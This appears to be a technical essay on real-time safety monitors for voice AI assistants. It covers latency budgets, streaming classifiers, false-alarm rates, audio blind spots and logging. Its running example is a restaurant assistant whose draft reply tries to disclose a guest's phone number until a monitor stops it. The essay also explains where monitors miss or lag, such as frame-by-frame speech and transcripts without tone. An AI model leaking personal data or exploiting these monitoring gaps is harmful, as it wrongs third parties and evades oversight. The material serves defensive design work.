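The caller waits about 0.3 seconds for the first check and never notices the others. The monitor reads the stranger's number, in the third row, at 0.59 seconds, while the assistant is still saying "Saturday". The system can then discard the text not yet spoken and finish the sentence with "at seven is taken, would eight suit you?", so the caller hears no correction.

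The system could also hold the whole reply until the last check, at 0.91 seconds. Waiting that long stays just within the second that people tolerate before a reply, and it removes the risk in the first row, where the monitor has to clear ten words before receiving the eleventh. With a 200-word reply, the same policy would mean more than three seconds of silence.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, describe a monitor for text chat that holds back each sentence until it passes a check, while the model writes the next one. A check took 36 milliseconds on average. For a typical reply of 160 tokens in 16 pieces, they calculated that pausing the model for every check would add 576 milliseconds. Overlapping the checks with the writing added only 36 milliseconds, as long as the model wrote no faster than 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the model wrote faster than the monitor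 could check, and the delay rose to about 100 milliseconds.

In speech, even the pauses would hardly matter after the first sentence, because each piece takes about three seconds to say.

### Voices with no lead

All of this depends on the text existing well before the sound. A full-duplex model such as Moshi produces speech in 80-millisecond frames, and it takes in the user's latest frame before choosing its own next one. *Context Spanning* (2026) reports that Moshi needs about 35 milliseconds to compute a frame. A fast monitor could run in the remaining 45 milliseconds, but it would have no later speech to check, because the model can't produce the sound for two seconds from now until it has heard what the user does in the meantime.

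At 2.5 words a second, such a reply takes four seconds to reach ten words. A monitor that reads ten words before releasing any of them therefore delays the voice by four seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds in the table. If it checks each frame instead, it gets a fifth of a word more each time.

Some current models have little computing time to spare either. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) reports that PersonaPlex, another full-duplex model, needed 0.60 seconds of computing for each second of audio but began producing gibberish in all 40 test runs. One fix raised the figure to 1.03, too slow for live speech, and a lighter one raised it to 0.75. *DuplexCadence* (2026) describes a live system whose average speaking step took 14% longer than the time available, until its developers reduced it to 2% under the limit. In the tests for *Conversation Is a Two-Body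 Problem* (2026), the model Raon could run in real time only with a graphics processor to itself. A monitor for such models should probably run on separate hardware.

Some designs fall in between. *DuplexOmni* (2026) describes a model that listens while it speaks but generates its text and speech in separate processes, so a monitor could read the text first. The interruption tests described at the start showed that some commercial services also send sound faster than it plays. A monitor between the service and the loudspeaker would have at least two seconds, or about five words, to work with.

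### Judging an unfinished answer

A classifier that has learned from finished answers does badly on unfinished ones. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained language models of three sizes to sort complete answers into harmful and harmless. They then ran the same classifiers on answers as they grew, judging again after every token, and counted an answer as harmful once the classifier had flagged k tokens. They call this rule *Delay-k*. Like wait-k, it fixes a number in advance, but it counts suspicious tokens instead of words read. For each classifier they chose the k from 1 to 10 that had worked best on separate data. The table gives the share of harmless answers that each one wrongly flagged:

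| Size of model | Complete answer | Ordinary classifier, growing answer | Streaming Content Monitor, growing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 3.2% | 12.4% | 3.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| 7 billion | 6.7% | 36.8% | 2.3% |

Ma and colleagues met the same problem when they ran full-sentence translation models on a wait-k schedule, and the solution is also similar. The Streaming Content Monitor in the last column was trained on answers with a label on every token. To save labeling work, Li and colleagues had a language model mark the harmful sentences, then treated the nouns, verbs and adjectives in them as the harmful words. The monitor was also trained to judge the whole answer, with a penalty for calling an answer harmful without finding a harmful token in it.

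A higher k makes the monitor more tolerant. As k increased from 1 to 10, the share of flagged answers that were harmful rose from about 0.84 to 0.98, and the share of harmful answers the monitor caught fell from 0.99 to 0.91. Li and colleagues suggest a low k for a children's filter and a higher one for customer service.

On average, the monitor needed only the first 18% of a harmful answer to detect it. The harmful answers in the data were about 416 words long, so 18% is around 75 words, or half a minute of speech. If a text model were writing ahead of the speech, the monitor would reach that point in just over a second. If the voice were generated frame by frame, the caller would already have heard all 75 words, although some of them would be harmless preamble.

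Qwen3Guard, a family of open monitors, has one version that reads complete answers and another that scores each token as it arrives. The streaming version flags an answer only after two suspicious tokens in a row, to avoid reacting to a single odd score. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) measures performance with F1, which reflects both missed harm and false alarms. On English answers, the largest size averages 83.9 when reading complete answers and 81.1 in streaming, and the gap is about the same for the smaller sizes. Both averages are slightly inflated because they use whichever of two strictness settings did better on each test. The two versions also differ in design, so reading only a prefix may explain only part of the gap.

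To find where an answer turns harmful, the Qwen team cut each training answer after every token and had several models continue it. A token counted as the turning point if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or borderline and a second model, looking only at the text so far, agreed that it was unsafe. Because of the second condition, the monitor doesn't react until harmful text has appeared, so in the restaurant example it would probably flag the answer at the digits.

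*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) drops the second condition. Its monitor, StreamGuard, anticipates the system's own output by learning to predict the average harmfulness of 16 continuations from each point. After "but I can give you", most continuations would offer another table, so the score stays low. After "the number of the guest who booked it", nearly all of them would reveal the number, so the monitor can stop the reply before the first digit.

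The two monitors were compared on 813 unsafe answers. A stop is "on time" if it comes by the end of the first unsafe sentence. The last column comes from a separate test on harmless answers that share wording with dangerous ones.

| | On time | Late | Never | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, same size | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
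| StreamGuard trained on the worst continuation | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |

StreamGuard caught more harm at the same rate of false alarms. Training on the worst of the 16 continuations, instead of their average, made it stop answers sooner but also more often by mistake. In 91% of the test answers the unsafe sentence is the first one, so the test provides little evidence about answers that start safe and become unsafe later, like the one with the phone number.

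Forecasting matters most when the text is not written ahead of the voice, as with Moshi. There, whether the monitor fires at the tenth word or the twenty-first determines whether the caller hears the number. When the text is written ahead, the difference doesn't affect her. Kavumba and colleagues' monitors and the Qwen monitors took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision, which would fit into Moshi's spare processing time.

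Most scores for monitors don't distinguish an early warning from a late detection. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied models that start repeating themselves and never stop. A rule that only checked whether a response had hit its length limit scored almost perfectly on the usual measure, though it can never give a warning. The researchers also tested *probes*, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations, with false alarms limited to 5%. For two of three models, the typical first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop began, or 40 to 70 seconds at speaking pace. For the third, it came after the loop had started.

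Repetition may be easier to predict than harmful content. But the simplest probes need almost no extra computation, which makes them attractive for a voice system that must work in 80-millisecond steps. Only someone with access to the model's internals can use them.

### How false alarms add up

A monitor that checks a reply many times has many chances to be wrong. Suppose it misfires on 0.5% of checks of harmless text. If the checks are independent, the chance that at least one of n checks misfires is

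1 − (1 − 0.005)^n

| Reply and schedule | Checks | Harmless replies stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words, a check every ten words | 5 | 2.5% |
| 400 words, a check every ten words | 40 | 18% |
| 50 words, a check every 80 milliseconds | 250 | 71% |

To stop only 1% of harmless replies over 40 checks, the monitor could misfire on no more than one check in 4,000.

Real checks aren't independent, because each one reads nearly the same text as the last. A monitor that wrongly flags a phrase will probably flag it again at the next check, so mistakes cluster in fewer replies and the totals are lower than in the table. SentGuard, for example, caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and flagged 7.4% of harmless ones at some point, with a range of roughly 4.5% to 15% across five tests. A 7.4% rate over 16 independent checks would be equivalent to about 0.5% per check.

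Other monitors do worse. Yu and colleagues also ran the five tests on OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.5, which had not been trained as a monitor, and it flagged more than one in six harmless answers on average. Long answers are wrongly flagged most often, as expected from the arithmetic. In one of the tests in *TRACE* (2026), most of the false alarms were on the longest fifth of the safe answers, a pattern that can't be seen in an overall average.

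Requiring two flags in a row, as Qwen3Guard does, would cut the 18% to about 0.1% if false flags were independent. Since neighboring tokens share almost all their context, false flags tend to come in pairs, so the actual reduction must be smaller.

Statisticians know this problem from experiments where someone checks the results after every new observation. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026) shows that the false alarm rate of an uncorrected test reaches about 24% after 200 observations, and 100% if testing never ends. Clinical trials handle this by planning the interim checks in advance. That is harder when the number of checks is unknown, so *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) limits the chance of any false alarm within a moving window and finds the threshold by simulation.

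De Negri and colleagues have a simpler solution for language models. They run the monitor on a set of harmless responses and choose the lowest threshold at which no more than, say, 5% of them raise any alarm. Counting whole responses accounts for the overlap between checks. The test set has to resemble live use, though, because a threshold that suits 50-word replies will stop too many 400-word ones. A restaurant might also prefer to limit false stops per call. If 5% of replies are falsely stopped and the mistakes are independent, about 40% of calls with ten replies would contain a false stop.

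Harmful replies are rare in most services, so most of the replies a monitor stops will be harmless. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful and the monitor flags 95% of harmful replies and 7.4% of harmless ones, only about one flagged reply in 80 is harmful. Stopping the assistant at every flag would make it very frustrating to talk to.

A better use of a flag is to hold the passage while a second model checks it. In the time budget above, a flag on words 11 to 20 leaves 3.8 seconds before the voice reaches that passage, which is long enough for a slower and more careful model. The second model has to make different mistakes from the first, and extra reasoning alone may not achieve that. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compared a monitor that gives its verdict directly with one that reasons in writing first and takes about 150 times as long. The two judged answers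 about equally well, and rerunning the second one's reasoning from scratch changed only 2.5% of its verdicts on text.

### What a transcript leaves out

These monitors read text, or activations from models that generate text. Yu and colleagues leave audio for later work, partly because it has no full stops to mark where a check should run.

If a model produces sound directly, a text monitor needs another source of text. Moshi writes an internal text stream alongside its speech, which a monitor can read. For a model without such a stream, a speech recognizer can transcribe the output, but the transcript lags behind the voice. The recognizer in Hu and Wang's system updated every 0.96 seconds. With that delay, the assistant could say two digits of the phone number before a monitor received any of them.

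*AudioGuard* (2026) points out that a transcript leaves out some risks, such as a child's voice or harmful sounds that aren't speech. Other risks can come from a combination, such as a false claim in a public figure's voice, where neither the words nor the voice alone would break a rule. AudioGuard therefore checks the sound and the transcript separately, then combines the results using a policy for each setting. A single model for both would need a large set of recordings labelled for sound and words, which is expensive, and would be hard to adapt when the rules change.

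Checking the transcript also misses tone. "Of course you can bring the children" can be friendly or insulting depending on how the assistant says it.

Live translation already has faults of this kind. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), a model card from August, warns that the translator's voice may shift after a long pause, or stay the same when several people speak in quick succession. A listener could then attribute correctly translated words to the wrong person. The card lists automated tests, human evaluations and safety reviews done before release, and refers to an older model's card for risks and mitigations. It describes no monitor that checks the translated speech as it plays.

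A monitor for a translator also has to compare the output with the source. If a speaker makes a threat, the correct translation contains a threat, and a monitor that reads only the output would block it. That monitor would also miss the error in "the US authorities are very concerned", which looks harmless although the speaker said "dissatisfied". When the translator has guessed, the relevant part of the source hasn't arrived, so the monitor can't make the comparison yet.

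The restaurant has the same problem with "Friday at seven is booked". No safety classifier would flag the sentence, because the error shows up only when the sentence is checked against the booking system, which has the booking on Saturday.

### What people can still do

People are too slow to check speech that a system releases within a second. If the text is written before it is spoken, a reviewer who reads four words a second would overtake the voice after the first few words and finish a 50-word reply about seven seconds before it. But this would take one reviewer for each call, and that person could answer the call instead. Reviewers who saw only flagged replies would still have too little time. A service with 100 calls in progress and two replies a minute in each, flagging 7.4% of replies, would raise an alarm about every four seconds, and reviewers would have a few seconds at most to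 read, decide and act on each one.

People have to make most of their decisions before the call. They can write rules that a program enforces without judgment, such as "never say a phone number other than the restaurant's own" or "never say a day that differs from the one in the booking system". The monitor checks these rules by comparing strings of text, which takes almost no time and raises few false alarms however often it runs. But the rules cover only what somebody thought of in advance. People also choose the thresholds, the value of k and the kind of error to limit, and De Negri and colleagues leave that choice to whoever runs the service. A restaurant loses a little goodwill from a false stop, while a crisis line might accept many false stops to avoid missing one dangerous reply.

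Robots need the same arrangement, because they can do damage before anyone can reach the off switch. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) proposes a layer that monitors for risks, such as an arm about to exceed its joint limits, and gates that block the movement. The robot's main software could not bypass these gates.

The option in Deepgram's voice agent that makes a function wait until the user's turn ends is also a rule set in advance. The agent holds its speech until the turn ends, whatever the reply contains, so the hold only keeps it from talking over the user. A developer can also switch off automatic turn detection, so that only a signal from the developer's program ends the turn. If a button triggers that signal, a person decides when the waiting functions run.

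The caller is the only person who is always present in time. Before charging a deposit, the assistant can ask, "That's forty dollars, which we can't refund. Shall I go ahead?" The question takes about five seconds, and the caller can take as long as she likes to answer. This works well for her own money and booking. It doesn't protect a stranger whose phone number she wants, because she will say yes, and it doesn't help if she has no right to make the request. People also get used to saying yes, so the assistant should ask only when the answer matters.

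After the call, people can review what happened, provided that the log keeps several versions of the reply apart. Like the models that Zhou and colleagues tested, a reviewer needs to know which words actually played. For the phone number, the log might read:

| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Drafted | "Saturday at seven is taken, but I can give you the number of the guest who booked it, which is...", with the digits |
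| Monitor | Stopped the draft at 0.59 seconds, personal information |
| Released | "Saturday at seven is taken, would eight suit you?" |
| Played | "Saturday at seven is taken, would", then the caller interrupted |

If the restaurant read only the last two rows, it would see a faultless call and never learn that its assistant tries to give out customers' numbers. It might warn a guest whose number never reached anyone if it read only the first row.

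For actions, Xu and colleagues want the record to run from the spoken request to its consequence, showing what the system committed to, which component made the decision, what evidence there is that the change took place, and what happened if the result differed from the intention. A log that ends with "booking sent" omits the last two.

The restaurant can also use its logs to check how accurate the monitor is. When the monitor stops a draft, the system can let the model finish writing without playing the result, which takes about a second of computing. A reviewer, or a slower model running overnight, can then count how many stopped drafts would have ended harmlessly, and check a sample of the released ones for harm the monitor missed. The restaurant can use those counts to set next week's threshold. The log now contains the stranger's phone number, so the restaurant has to limit who can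 open it and delete old entries.
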